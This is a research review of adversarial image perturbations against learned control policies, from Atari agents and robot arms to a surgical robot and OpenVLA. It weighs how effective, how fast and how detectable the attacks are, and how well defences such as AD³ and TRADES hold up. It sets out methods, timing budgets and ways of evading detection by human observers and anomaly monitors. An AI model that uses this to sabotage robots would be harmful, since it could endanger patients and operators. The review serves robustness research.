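The Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. The DQN agent scored 21 without an attack, −21 under FGSM or the four patterns, and −19.8 under the single pattern. In Freeway, its score fell from 34 to 0 under FGSM, 2.1 under the four patterns, and 4.0 under the single pattern. Random noise of the same size did little harm.

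FGSM, which *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) first applied to Atari agents, was the most effective attack overall and worked at smaller bounds than the others. The four patterns were the second most effective in almost every test and cut the agents' scores by more than half at bounds of 0.004 and above. The single pattern needed a bound of about 0.006 to be effective.

Fixed patterns may work better on Atari games because the frames look alike. To test how much the averaged gradient depends on this similarity, Tekgul and Marchal computed one for ImageNet, where every photograph is different. It fooled the classifier on at most 30% of the images, compared with 78% for a universal perturbation built step by step as above. The step-by-step construction therefore seems the safer choice for an attacker who cannot predict what the camera will show.

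The walking agents were much harder to disturb. Effective attacks on them required a perturbation bound of about 0.2, 20 times the bound in the games, though changes to sensor readings and pixels are not directly comparable. FGSM did the most damage in Humanoid, but in Walker2d the stored pattern did more damage than FGSM at bounds of 0.12 and above. Tekgul and Marchal attribute the difficulty to their loss function, which targets the critic's estimate. They suggest attacking the policy's output directly but leave that to later work. Their preparation times for the walking tasks are for a bound of 0.02, about a tenth of the bound required for an effective attack.

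### The same attack on an agent with a longer memory

In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Tekgul and Marchal's stored pattern against DreamerV3. DreamerV3 belongs to the same family as the controllers in *ARB4WM*, so it retains information from more than the last four images. The perturbation bound was 24/255, or 0.094.

The pattern lowered the agent's reward by 23% in a walking task with camera images, compared with 2% to 19% for four attacks that computed a new perturbation for each frame. In Pong, the same method lowered the score only from 21 to 18, even though the perturbation bound was nine times the one at which Tekgul and Marchal's DQN agent had lost every point. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak result to the pattern being static. But three of the four per-frame attacks were about as weak, leaving scores between 16 and 19, so the agent may be harder to fool.

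Their own attack, CIVA, combines offline preparation with online gradient steps:

1. Run eight steps of PGD on each of 600 recorded frames, with the aim of lowering the critic's estimate.
2. Extract the 32 patterns that best account for these 600 perturbations, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
3. During the attack, take eight gradient steps per frame to find the most harmful mixture of the 32 patterns.
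4. Blend the new mixture with the previous one, giving the previous one a weight of 75%, so that the perturbation changes smoothly.

CIVA lowered the reward by 26% in the walking task, only slightly more than the fixed pattern did. In Pong it lowered the score to 3, but the agent still finished ahead of its opponent. All the Pong scores are whole numbers, although each is supposedly an average over five games, so the games may have been nearly identical.

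Eight ordinary PGD steps on the full image lowered the walking reward by only 13%. The comparison with CIVA may be unfair, because ordinary PGD changed the images much less. Their similarity to the originals was 0.91 out of 1, against 0.71 for CIVA, which suggests ordinary PGD used less of the permitted bound.

Wang and colleagues also report that CIVA takes about a tenth as long per frame as PGD on the full image, because it adjusts 32 numbers instead of 12,288. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the method, in which each CIVA step computes the gradient for every pixel before converting it into a change in the 32 weights. That requires the same forward and backward pass as a PGD step. They give no times in milliseconds.

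### Three defences and where they failed

Tekgul and Marchal tested two existing defences on DQN agents. The first, Visual Foresight, predicts the current frame from the previous three frames and the actions taken. It then compares the agent's estimates for the predicted and actual frames. If they differ too much, the agent takes the action it would choose for the predicted frame.

The second, SA-MDP, penalises the agent during training whenever a small change to the observation could alter its decision. Its agents had trained with a bound of 1/255, about 0.004, on that change, because training with larger bounds led to poor play.

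The table shows average scores in Pong.

| Bound | Defence | FGSM | Four patterns | Single pattern | Averaged gradient, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | −21.0 | −21.0 | −19.8 | −21.0 |
| | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −21.0 |
| | SA-MDP | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.02 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | 9.4 | 5.3 | −20.5 |
| | SA-MDP | −14.6 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| 0.05 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 | −21.0 |
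| | SA-MDP | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |

Visual Foresight fully restores the score under FGSM at every bound but fails completely against the stored averaged gradient. The paper lists the four patterns among the attacks that Visual Foresight defends against, but the agent still scores between 0.7 and 9.4 out of 21 under them.

A likely reason for the failures is that the defence predicts from frames that the attacker may also have perturbed. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) acknowledges this but expects little harm, because the perturbation targets the policy and not the predictor. But a pattern that is the same in every frame may look like part of the scene. The predictor would then reproduce it, and the predicted frame would mislead the agent just as the real one does.

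SA-MDP worked perfectly at a perturbation bound of 0.01 but collapsed at 0.02, five times its training bound. It withstood larger perturbations in Freeway, where the agent scored 30 without an attack, 29 to 30 at a bound of 0.02 and about 21 at 0.05. A test at a single bound could have made the defence look either excellent or useless, depending on the bound chosen.

Tekgul and Marchal's own defence, AD³, monitors the agent's actions rather than the images. It records how often each action follows another in 12 normal games, then uses 24 more to learn how far a normal game can deviate from this record. During play, it tracks the same frequencies and raises an alarm if they stay too far from the record.

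In Pong, AD³ detected all five attacks on all three agents without a false alarm. It ignores the first 400 decisions and then evaluates windows of 200. If a full window has to pass before an alarm, the earliest alarm comes after 600 decisions, or 40 seconds at 15 decisions a second. Breakout was harder because an attacked game could end after 112 decisions. With shorter windows, three in ten alarms for the DQN agent were false under most attacks, and AD³ detected only 20% of the attacks with the stored averaged gradient. In Freeway, it missed half of the attacks with a new averaged gradient on the PPO agent because they changed too few of the agent's actions.

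An alarm from AD³ doesn't correct the agent's actions. Tekgul and Marchal propose suspending the game, and they count a suspended game as not lost, which gives AD³ a perfect record in Pong. However, a walking robot or a moving car can't always stop safely. An attacker who knows about AD³ could perturb fewer frames to avoid detection, though Tekgul and Marchal point out this would weaken the attack.

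### One stored pattern for each action

A universal perturbation of this kind makes the agent choose a wrong action but doesn't control which one. In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020) prepared a separate pattern, or mask, for every action in the game, so the attacker can steer the agent by switching between masks.

To build the mask for an action a, the program adds it to the newest frame of recorded states and adjusts it to raise the average log-probability that the agent chooses a. It does this with many small gradient steps over 10,000 recorded observations and clips the mask to the bound. An extra term in the objective keeps the mask faint. (As printed, the term has a plus sign and would reward strong masks, but the results show that it did the opposite.)

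During the game, the attacker runs a second policy of their choice on the same scene to select the action the agent should take, then adds the corresponding mask to the incoming frame. The online computation is one forward pass of the second policy and one addition. The attacker needs read access to the agent's memory, but not write access.

Hussenot and colleagues attacked DQN agents in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, trying to make them take the actions that a second policy would choose. They used Rainbow, a better player, as the second policy, so a successful attack would raise the agent's score to Rainbow's level. Raising the score is an unusual aim for an attack, but it shows whether the attacker controls the agent's behaviour over a whole game or merely disrupts it. When the bound was at least 0.04 and the attack gave little weight to keeping the masks faint, they redirected more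 than 99% of actions and the agent matched Rainbow's score. In one setting where the masks redirected 85% of actions, the agent never reached Rainbow's score, presumably because its other actions led it into situations that Rainbow would have avoided.

The baseline was FGSM applied only to the newest frame, the variant that avoids the stored-frame problem. This version of FGSM redirected at most about 75% of actions in Space Invaders and never matched Rainbow's score. The masks were also fainter than FGSM's perturbations. For example, at a bound of 0.03, the mask for "do nothing" in Space Invaders had an overall length of 0.78, compared with 2.52 for FGSM.

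The mask takes many gradient steps to compute and FGSM takes only one, so the result may largely reflect this difference in computation and does not show that a fixed mask is better than a perturbation made for each frame. Hussenot and colleagues left out iterative attacks because they considered them too slow. Tekgul and Marchal's later timings suggest that an attack on a DQN agent of this size could have run about a dozen steps in the time available, which would have made the comparison fairer.

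CopyCAT depends on the agent having a short list of possible actions. A robot arm with continuous joint movements has no such list, so the attacker would have to prepare masks for a selection of movements, and the arm would follow the attacker's chosen policy only roughly.

### Robot arms trained by imitation

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested universal perturbations on simulated robot arms that had learned from human demonstrations. The arms had to lift a cube (Lift), move a can into a bin (Can) and fit a square nut over a rod (Square). Each policy received images from two cameras. The bound on the perturbations was 16/256.

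The demonstrations include the human's actions, so the attacker knows the correct action for each recorded image. The attack is PGD applied to the whole data set instead of a single image. In each round, the program adds the pattern to all the images, sums the gradients of the policy's training loss, and moves the pattern one small step in the direction given by the sign of that sum.

The five policies differ in how they arrive at an action:

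- Vanilla BC (behaviour cloning) maps the image directly to an action.
- LSTM-GMM also remembers earlier images and outputs a range of likely actions.
- IBC scores many candidate actions and picks the best.
- Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a series of actions over several passes.
- VQ-BET chooses from a learned set of short movements and then adjusts them.

The table shows success rates over 150 trials, before and under attack.

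| Policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| IBC | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BET | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

A single stored pattern made four of the five policies fail almost completely at the two harder tasks, Can and Square. Kalra and colleagues suggest that Lift, in which the robot lifts a cube, leaves more room for error. The Lift results for Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 35 percentage points. IBC withstood the attack on Lift, but its results on Can and Square don't measure its robustness, because it could hardly do those tasks even without the attack.

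Random noise within the same bound reduced LSTM-GMM's success on Lift to 41%, so the pattern's design does not account for all of the damage. The other policies performed about as well with noise as with clean images.

Knowing the target network's exact weights helps the attacker more on some tasks than on others. On Lift, a pattern computed for one Vanilla BC network left that network with a 7% success rate, but a separately trained copy still succeeded 77% of the time. On Can, a pattern computed for Diffusion Policy made a separately trained copy fail every time and reduced the success rates of Vanilla BC to 1% and VQ-BET to 50%.

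Kalra and colleagues give no running times and did not try FGSM or PGD on individual frames, so their results don't show how much less effective a fixed pattern is than one computed for each frame. That loss may matter less for large policies than for Atari agents. Adding a stored pattern takes the same time whatever the size of the network, so it is an obvious candidate when a single gradient step would miss the deadline. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) includes a stored pattern among its attacks on a surgical robot.

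## Three attack methods timed on a surgical robot

In *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed a stored pattern, PGD and a perturbation generator on a real surgical robot. PGD took 84 ms to 5.3 seconds per camera image, depending on the policy. The generator took 4 to 20 ms.

### The robot and the trials

The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory platform for surgical robotics. Jin and colleagues trained policies for two short surgical tasks and tested them on phantoms, soft models of human tissue. In debridement, the removal of dead tissue from a wound, the gripper had to pick up a piece of foam and drop it into a container. In suturing, it had to push a needle into a raised wound. An experienced operator demonstrated debridement 80 times and suturing 100 times.

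They trained three kinds of policy on these demonstrations:

- ACT computes a whole series of actions in one pass through the network.
- Diffusion Policy, which Kalra and colleagues also attacked, refines random numbers into actions.
- π₀ also refines random numbers into actions, but it is built around a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text from the web.

Each policy received one image of 224 by 224 pixels and the robot's joint positions. The attacker could change only the image. In a disruptive attack, the attacker tried to move the policy's action as far as possible from the one it would otherwise have chosen. In a steering attack, the attacker tried to move one joint in a chosen direction.

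The study included 620 trials, ten for each combination of policy, task and attack. The main comparison used 480 of them, and 80 tested attacks prepared for a different policy or task. The other 60 presumably tested defences.

The table shows how often the policies completed debridement under disruptive attacks, and how long it took to compute and load each perturbation.

| Attack | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π₀ |
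|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Random noise | 90% (0.1 ms) | 80% (0.1 ms) | 60% (0.1 ms) |
| Universal perturbation | 60% (0.1 ms) | 50% (0.1 ms) | 0% (0.1 ms) |
| PGD | 0% (84 ms) | 0% (4,642 ms) | 0% (3,050 ms) |
| Generator | 0% (3.9 ms) | 0% (7.4 ms) | 0% (7.8 ms) |

In suturing, PGD and the generator again made every trial fail. The universal perturbation reduced success from 60% to 10% for ACT, from 70% to 30% for Diffusion Policy and from 50% to 20% for π₀. Jin and colleagues explain that suturing leaves less room for error, because a slightly misdirected needle can miss one side of the wound or snap.

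With only ten trials per condition, the individual success rates are uncertain. A policy that fails all ten trials could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. ACT's drop from nine successes to six under the universal perturbation could easily be due to chance, since a drop at least that large would occur about 15% of the time without any real effect. The overall result is much more certain. Averaged over all disruptive and steering attacks, success fell from 72% to 11%, a drop of 61 percentage points (which Jin and colleagues report as 61%).

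PGD's perfect success rate doesn't show that it works in real time. The paper gives neither the control rate nor the graphics card used. All three policies output a chunk of several actions from each image, so an attacker may have longer than one control period. But people who watched the attacked video noticed that it slowed down, which suggests that the robot waited for the attack to finish.

Pausing does little harm on a foam phantom because the foam stays still. After five seconds the robot continues in the same scene, much like a controller in a paused simulator. The self-driving car, however, kept moving while PGD stalled its controller. Living tissue moves with breathing and heartbeat, so a long pause during an operation could by itself disrupt the robot's movement, and the perturbation might no longer match the scene.

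### Why refined actions make gradients expensive

A gradient step on ACT takes one forward and one backward pass. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which introduced ACT, gives an inference time of about 10 ms for a network of 80 million weights. That version processed four camera images, each about six times as large as the single image in the surgical trials, so the surgical version was probably faster.

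Diffusion Policy and π₀ produce their actions in a loop. Let A_K be the random numbers at the start and o the observation. Each pass computes a slightly less noisy set of actions from the previous one:

Aₖ₋₁ = Rₖ(Aₖ, o)

After K passes the policy has its final actions A₀. The observation enters every pass, so a change to the image affects the result in K places. The derivative of the final actions with respect to the observation is therefore a sum:

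dA₀/do = Σₖ (∂A₀/∂Aₖ₋₁) · (∂Rₖ/∂o), for k = 1 to K

The first factor in each term describes how a change after pass k carries through the remaining passes. To compute the sum, the attacker runs all K passes forwards, keeps their intermediate results in memory, and then works backwards through the passes one at a time.

PGD repeats this refinement loop at every gradient step. With N gradient steps and K refinements, an attack needs N × K forward passes through the refining network and the same number of backward passes, all in sequence. For 20 gradient steps and ten refinements, that is 200 passes in each direction, compared with 20 for ACT.

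In π₀, the vision-language model processes the image once, and all ten refinements reuse the result. This first part takes 46 of the 73 ms that one inference needs on an RTX 4090 graphics card, and the ten refinements take the other 27 ms (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π₀*, 2024). A PGD attacker can't reuse the result across gradient steps because each step changes the image, so every step has to repeat the slow first part and also run a backward pass through it.

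How the time divides depends on the hardware and the model. *AdaVLA* (2026) timed π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to fit on a robot. One inference took 954 ms, including 558 ms for the ten refinements. A single gradient step on this computer would take almost two seconds, by the rule of thumb that a step takes twice as long as inference. *MambaAct* (2026) reports that policies of this type commonly use ten refinements, and that the computation needed to produce actions grows roughly in proportion to the number of refinements.

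Jin and colleagues attribute PGD's long running times to model size, but their figures do not fit this well. PGD took about 50% longer on Diffusion Policy than on π₀, which has 3.3 billion parameters and is by far the largest of the three policies. Inference time matches the running times better. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) reports that ten refinements took 100 ms on an RTX 3080, about 40% longer than π₀'s 73 ms on a faster card. The surgical version may also have used more than ten refinements, since *STEP* (2026) states that policies of this kind typically need nearly 100 for high-quality actions.

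Jin and colleagues don't give the number of gradient steps in the surgical paper, but π₀'s inference time of 73 ms allows a guess. If a gradient step takes twice as long as inference, or 146 ms, about 21 steps would fit into the 3,050 ms attack on π₀. If they took 20 steps against every policy, each step took about 4 ms on ACT, 150 ms on π₀ and 230 ms on Diffusion Policy. An attacker could then meet a 50 ms deadline against ACT by taking fewer steps, but even one step would be too slow against the other two policies.

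### A shorter route through a diffusion policy

Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, used a loss that needs only one refinement rather than the whole chain. During training, a diffusion policy receives a correct action with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. The attack perturbs the image so that this prediction goes wrong. The targeted version aims to make the network treat an action of the attacker's choice as the correct one.

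They compared this loss with the direct loss, which measures the change in the final action. The test task was lifting a block with a simulated robot arm, and every attack took 50 gradient steps on an RTX 3090.

| What the loss measures | Time per attack, untargeted / targeted | Policy's success, untargeted / targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Final action, all refinements | 70 s / 67 s | 100% / 52% |
| Final action, eight refinements | 6.5 s / 5.8 s | 90% / 24% |
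| Noise prediction, one refinement | 1.8 s / 1.3 s | 62% / 2% |

The running time rises almost in proportion to the chain's length. The direct loss was also less effective, although it measures exactly what the attacker wants to change. Chen and colleagues suspect that the policy's randomness is the cause. The gradient describes how the image affects actions that start from one set of random numbers, but the policy then starts from a different set.

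Jin and colleagues' loss also measures the final action, so some of their 4.6 seconds was probably avoidable. The shortcut would still have been too slow for 50 steps, because each gradient step takes 26 to 36 ms. Only one step would fit into a 50 ms control period, even without allowing time for the policy to run.

Chen and colleagues also tested the attack with fewer gradient steps. The policy lifted the block in 66% of the runs with 50 steps, 80% with 20 and 94% with ten. Unlike the shortened attacks on image classifiers by Guesmi and colleagues, these used larger steps when there were fewer of them, so the combined length of the steps was always twice the bound. The attack therefore weakened because it had fewer steps, not because the perturbation was smaller. Each gradient uses freshly drawn noise, so a longer run also benefits from averaging over more draws.

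These experiments also compare a fixed pattern with a perturbation computed for each image, which Kalra and colleagues' study of robot arms did not do. When the policy was trained on demonstrations by skilled operators, its success at moving a can fell from 92% to 10% under the fixed pattern and to 2% under the untargeted attack computed for each image. Its success at fitting a square nut over a peg fell from 92% to 4% under the fixed pattern and to 0% under the attack on each image. Computing a new perturbation each time gained the attacker little at these two tasks. But at lifting the block, success fell from 100% to only 94% under a fixed targeted pattern, and to 2% when the attacker computed the targeted perturbation for each image.

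### What the generator does before the operation

The perturbation generator in the surgical trials is a small convolutional network. Jin and colleagues trained it using the recorded demonstrations and the policy's weights. They kept the policy fixed and adjusted the generator until its perturbations caused large errors in the policy's actions.

This training still needs gradients through the policy, including any chain of refinements, but the attacker completes it before the robot starts.

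The generator's running time should be the same for every policy, but the measured times ranged from about 4 ms with ACT to almost 20 ms with Diffusion Policy during suturing. This may be because the generator and the policy shared a graphics card.

Jin and colleagues designed the Temporal Photometric Attack to make its perturbations look like a change in lighting. Training penalises the generator when the attacked image differs from a version of the original with adjusted brightness, contrast or tone. This penalty is a softer limit than the perturbation bound ε on the other two attacks, because the generator can make a larger change wherever the gain for the attack outweighs the penalty.

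The generator changed the images more visibly than PGD did. Jin and colleagues measured similarity with SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. In the disruptive debridement trials, images attacked with PGD scored 0.96 or 0.97, while those attacked with the generator scored 0.81 for ACT, 0.68 for Diffusion Policy and 0.76 for π₀.

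Because the generator had more freedom to change the image, the times and success rates don't show that it matches PGD in a few hundredths or thousandths of the online time. A fair test would either hold the generator's output to ε or give PGD the same lighting penalty. The suturing results make it less likely that this freedom explains all of the generator's success. Its images for ACT and Diffusion Policy were closer to the originals than PGD's (SSIM of 0.95 and 0.94 against 0.91 for both), and the policies still failed every trial. But SSIM doesn't limit the change to each pixel, so this comparison is also uneven.

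All the attacks in the main comparison are white-box, and the universal perturbation and the generator also need the training data. To test an attack without white-box access to the target policy, Jin and colleagues trained a generator against ACT and used it on π₀. The disruptive version still worked in suturing, probably in part because both policies had learned from the same demonstrations. Keeping a policy's weights secret may therefore offer little protection if its training data is public. A generator trained for debridement was much less effective in suturing, and the universal perturbation transferred poorly to a new policy or a new task.

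### Failure in the chosen direction

Making a policy fail is easier than controlling how it fails. To measure how well an attack steered the robot, Jin and colleagues compared the attacked joint's movement with the movement the policy would otherwise have made. They expressed the shift as a percentage of the original action, positive if it was in the attacker's chosen direction and negative if it was the other way.

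| Attack | Debridement: ACT | Debridement: Diffusion Policy | Debridement: π₀ | Suturing: ACT | Suturing: Diffusion Policy | Suturing: π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| PGD | 0.8% | −1.1% | −0.6% | 0.2% | −0.1% | −0.3% |
| Generator | 4.6% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The universal perturbation barely moved the joint in the chosen direction, and PGD moved it the wrong way on two of the three policies. On the project page for *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, the PGD steering video is captioned "Slow and ineffective". Yet the success rate under PGD steering was 0% in every case except debridement with ACT, where it was 20%, so task success alone would have made PGD look like an excellent steering attack.

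Jin and colleagues attribute the weak results to the strict perturbation bound, since a steering attack has to control both the direction and the size of the shift. The randomness that Chen and colleagues suspected may also contribute. ACT gives the same actions for the same observation, and it is the only policy that PGD steered in the intended direction. Diffusion Policy and π₀ start from new random numbers each time, so a perturbation tuned to one draw may push the next in another direction. The generator is trained on many draws, so its perturbations have to work for most of them.

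Even the generator's shifts are small, at 0.2% to 4.6% of each action, but they all tend in the same direction. Jin and colleagues report that the shifts add up over successive movements until the gripper is clearly off course. The effect was weaker in suturing than in debridement, probably because the phantom held the needle and resisted the wrist's movement. In debridement, the wrist was free for most of the task.

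### How soon people noticed

A surgeon supervising such a robot watches the same video that the policy receives and could intervene if it looked wrong. In an informal study, nine observers noticed PGD after 1.8 seconds, the generator's perturbations after 5.2 seconds and the universal perturbation after 6.3 seconds.

PGD came first even though its individual images were among the closest to the originals in debridement. One reason is that the video slowed down. If each image is held until the attack finishes, the video can show only 12 images a second at 84 ms per image, and at 4.6 seconds per image it is practically a series of stills. The other likely reason is flicker, because PGD computes each perturbation independently and the faint pattern changes from one image to the next. In debridement with Diffusion Policy, Jin and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.936 between consecutive attacked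 images under PGD, compared with 0.989 under the universal perturbation and 0.986 under the generator.

The study's results cannot separate the effect of the slowdown from that of the flicker. An attacker with a much faster computer would avoid the slowdown but not the flicker, and observers might then take longer than 1.8 seconds. Recording the PGD images and playing them back at normal speed could test this. The order of the other two attacks is also uncertain, since 5.2 and 6.3 seconds are close for a group of nine.

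The observers also knew less about the scene than a surgeon would, and may have had less to do. During an operation, a surgeon could notice an unnatural movement of the needle before anything odd in the image, or could miss a gradual change in brightness while concentrating on the tissue. There is no evidence yet for either possibility, because today's commercial da Vinci systems move under a surgeon's direct control and no trial involved a clinical system or a patient.

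### Compression and adversarial training

Jin and colleagues tested two existing defences, JPEG compression and a form of adversarial training known as TRADES. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and stores the finest detail in each block only coarsely. Compressing an image before the policy receives it should therefore weaken a faint pattern that changes from pixel to pixel. Compression is quick and requires no change to the policy, which makes it attractive for a controller with a deadline.

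JPEG compression is less suited to countering the generator's perturbations, which change overall brightness or contrast. JPEG preserves this information because people notice when it is missing. An attacker who knows about the compression can also prepare perturbations that survive it, so a test with perturbations made for uncompressed images may overstate the protection.

TRADES changes the policy itself. Each training step searches for a small perturbation that alters the policy's output as much as possible, then adjusts the weights so that the policy matches the demonstrations on clean images and keeps its output steady under the perturbation. A weighting factor sets how much steadiness counts relative to matching the demonstrations. For policies that refine their actions, the search is slow for the same reason that PGD is.

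In the surgical trials, this training reduced the success rate without any attack from 0.9 to 0.3, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance even with only ten trials. The two undefended policies that completed debridement nine times out of ten still did better than 0.3 under the disruptive universal perturbation, with ACT at 0.6 and Diffusion Policy at 0.5. At these rates, installing the defence in a hospital would cause more failed operations than that attack would. A different weighting factor, or more training data than 80 or 100 demonstrations, might have reduced the success rate less.

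## Large robot policies that plan several actions at a time

The policies on the surgical robot computed several actions from each camera image. Such a policy processes images less often than the robot moves, so an attacker can have half a second or more to compute a perturbation for each image, instead of a few hundredths of a second. Recent papers on attacks against large robot policies report computing times in that range, but the simulations probably paused during the computation. The attacks that worked on moving robots used perturbations computed earlier.

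### The deadline for a chunk of actions

An action chunk is a sequence of actions that the policy outputs at once. *Physical AI*, a survey from 2026, separates the number of actions the policy predicts, the number the robot carries out before it plans again, and the number it carries out per second (*Physical AI* (2026)). If the robot carries out H actions from each chunk at f actions per second, it needs a new chunk every H/f seconds. This interval replaces the control period in the time budget. With a response time r for computing the chunk and a time g for one gradient step, the number of steps that fit is

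K = (H/f − r) / g, rounded down.

π₀, the largest of the three policies in the surgical trials, predicts 50 actions at a time. According to *π₀*, robots that carry out 50 actions a second run the policy again after 25 of them, and slower robots, with 20 actions a second, do so after 16. The table assumes 73 ms for one inference and about 146 ms for one gradient step, as in the estimate for the surgical trials.

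| | One action per image | π₀, fast robots | π₀, slower robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per second, f | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Actions carried out per image, H | 1 | 25 | 16 |
| Time between chunks, H/f | 20 ms | 500 ms | 800 ms |
| Time left after inference | none | 427 ms | 727 ms |
| Gradient steps that fit, K | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The PGD attack that Jin and colleagues ran on their surgical version of π₀ took about three seconds, so it would miss both deadlines.

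These figures assume that the robot takes its next image as soon as it starts on a new chunk. Many robots take it much later. In synchronous execution, the robot finishes its actions, takes an image and stands still until the next chunk is ready. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes this as the default in many earlier systems, including π₀. Synchronous execution leaves the attacker no unused time, because every gradient step lengthens the pause. A synchronous robot could avoid pauses only if inference took less than one control period, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls practically unattainable.

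In asynchronous execution, the robot computes the next chunk while it carries out the current one. If b actions remain when it takes the image, the perturbed image has to reach the policy within b/f − r seconds. A fast π₀ robot that took its image with four actions left would have 80 ms, and inference takes 73 ms, leaving the attacker 7 ms. The 427 ms in the table is therefore the most that this schedule allows, and an attacker can't work out the actual time available from the chunk length alone.

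Some policies leave an attacker little time. The humanoid robot in *ω-0* (2026) carries out 8 of 25 predicted actions before it takes a new image, and one inference takes about 140 ms. At an assumed rate of 50 actions a second, 8 actions last 160 ms, which leaves at most 20 ms for an attack. *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts that inference delays will grow as models get larger and run on remote computers. The deadline may also vary between chunks. *React When You Need To* (2026) adapts the time between inferences to changes in the robot's surroundings, so an attacker would have to guess how many attack steps fit.

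### What a late perturbation costs

When a controller decides 50 times a second, an attacker who misses one image can try again 20 ms later. A 50 Hz robot running π₀ carries out 25 actions before the policy uses a new image, so the attacker's next chance comes after half a second. A perturbation that arrives after the policy has received the clean image has no effect on those 25 actions.

The attacker could instead hold the image back until the perturbation is ready, but this delays the new chunk, so a synchronous robot stands still for longer. Black and colleagues point out that such pauses slow the robot down and also change how it moves, which takes it outside its training conditions. The delay could therefore do harm by itself, but it would be as easy to notice as the self-driving car's stalls.

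An asynchronous robot keeps moving while it computes the next chunk, but it can't use the first actions of a chunk that arrives late. Suppose the robot takes an image after 25 of its 50 predicted actions and continues with the other 25. Two gradient steps and one inference take 365 ms, so the first 18 actions of the new chunk arrive too late and 32 remain usable. Six gradient steps would increase the delay to 949 ms. The old chunk runs out after 500 ms, so the robot would stall for almost half a second.

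Black and colleagues developed real-time chunking, which makes robots more tolerant of delay. The method estimates the next delay from recent ones and keeps the actions the robot will carry out during that time fixed. It then computes the rest of the new chunk of actions to continue smoothly from the old one. With it, a two-armed robot could light a match despite delays of more than 300 ms.

The paper does not test the method under attack. The method could help an attacker, because a robot that copes with 300 ms of delay may show no outward sign of an attack that adds 200 ms. It could also hinder an attacker, because it pulls each new chunk towards the previous one, so the first perturbed chunk would probably change the movement less abruptly.

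A perturbation that arrives on time has more effect on these policies than on a controller that takes a new image after every action. One perturbed image determines a chunk of 25 actions, and the policy can't correct them until it receives the next image. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that chunks make the policy replan less often and the movement smoother. Black and colleagues add that chunks make a robot less responsive to new information. *Physical AI* notes that local control and safety monitoring may continue during a chunk, so a force limit could still stop an arm that presses too hard.

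### Attacking visual features instead of actions

A vision-language-action model is a large network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, attacked OpenVLA, a model of this kind with 7 billion weights. It processes an image in three stages:

1. Two visual encoders turn the image into features, which are lists of numbers that describe each part of it.
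2. A small network called the projector converts the features into a form that the language model can process.
3. The language model combines them with the instruction and outputs an action with seven components: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

An attack that measures the change in the action needs a gradient through all three stages, and the language model contains most of the weights. ADVLA measures the change after the second stage instead. If F(x) stands for the projected features of the clean image and F(x′) for those of the perturbed one, the loss is

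L = 1 − cosine similarity of F(x′) and F(x).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the loss is zero at the clean image and grows as the features change direction. PGD increases this loss without running the language model forward or backward. The attack starts from random noise because the gradient of the loss is zero at the clean image.

Distorting the features is faster, but the attacker can't choose what the robot does when it fails, because the loss doesn't include a target action. The attacker also needs to know less about the model, since the weights of the encoders and the projector are enough. Li and colleagues report that developers usually take visual encoders from existing models and change them little or not at all, so keeping only the language model secret may offer little protection.

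Zhang and colleagues measured about 0.06 seconds per iteration of the attack on an H100, a graphics processor for data centres. They limited the perturbation to 4/255 and tested the attack on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks, with 500 runs per group.

| Gradient steps | Computing time per image | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% |
| 4 | 0.24 s | 90.7% |
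| 5 | 0.30 s | 99.75% |
| 6 | 0.36 s | 100% |

Random noise of the same size left the failure rate at about 25%. A version of the attack that changed only the tenth of the image that the encoder weighted most heavily did just as well, with a failure rate of 91.4% after four steps and 100% after six.

Each step had size 1/255, so an attack starting from a clean image needs at least four steps to reach the bound. Zhang and colleagues also tried two steps with a bound of 2/255, which raised the failure rate only to 39%. Because this test reduced both the number of steps and the size of the perturbation, it doesn't show what an attacker with time for only two steps could do. Such an attacker could use steps of 2/255 and reach the original bound in about 0.12 seconds.

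The printed update formula clips each step to the bound rather than clipping the sum of all steps. Since a step is only 1/255, this clipping has no effect. If the program followed the formula, six steps could change a pixel by 6/255, on top of the starting noise, and part of the rise from 90.7% to 100% would then come from a larger perturbation. The program may well have clipped the sum correctly, but the published description doesn't show whether it did.

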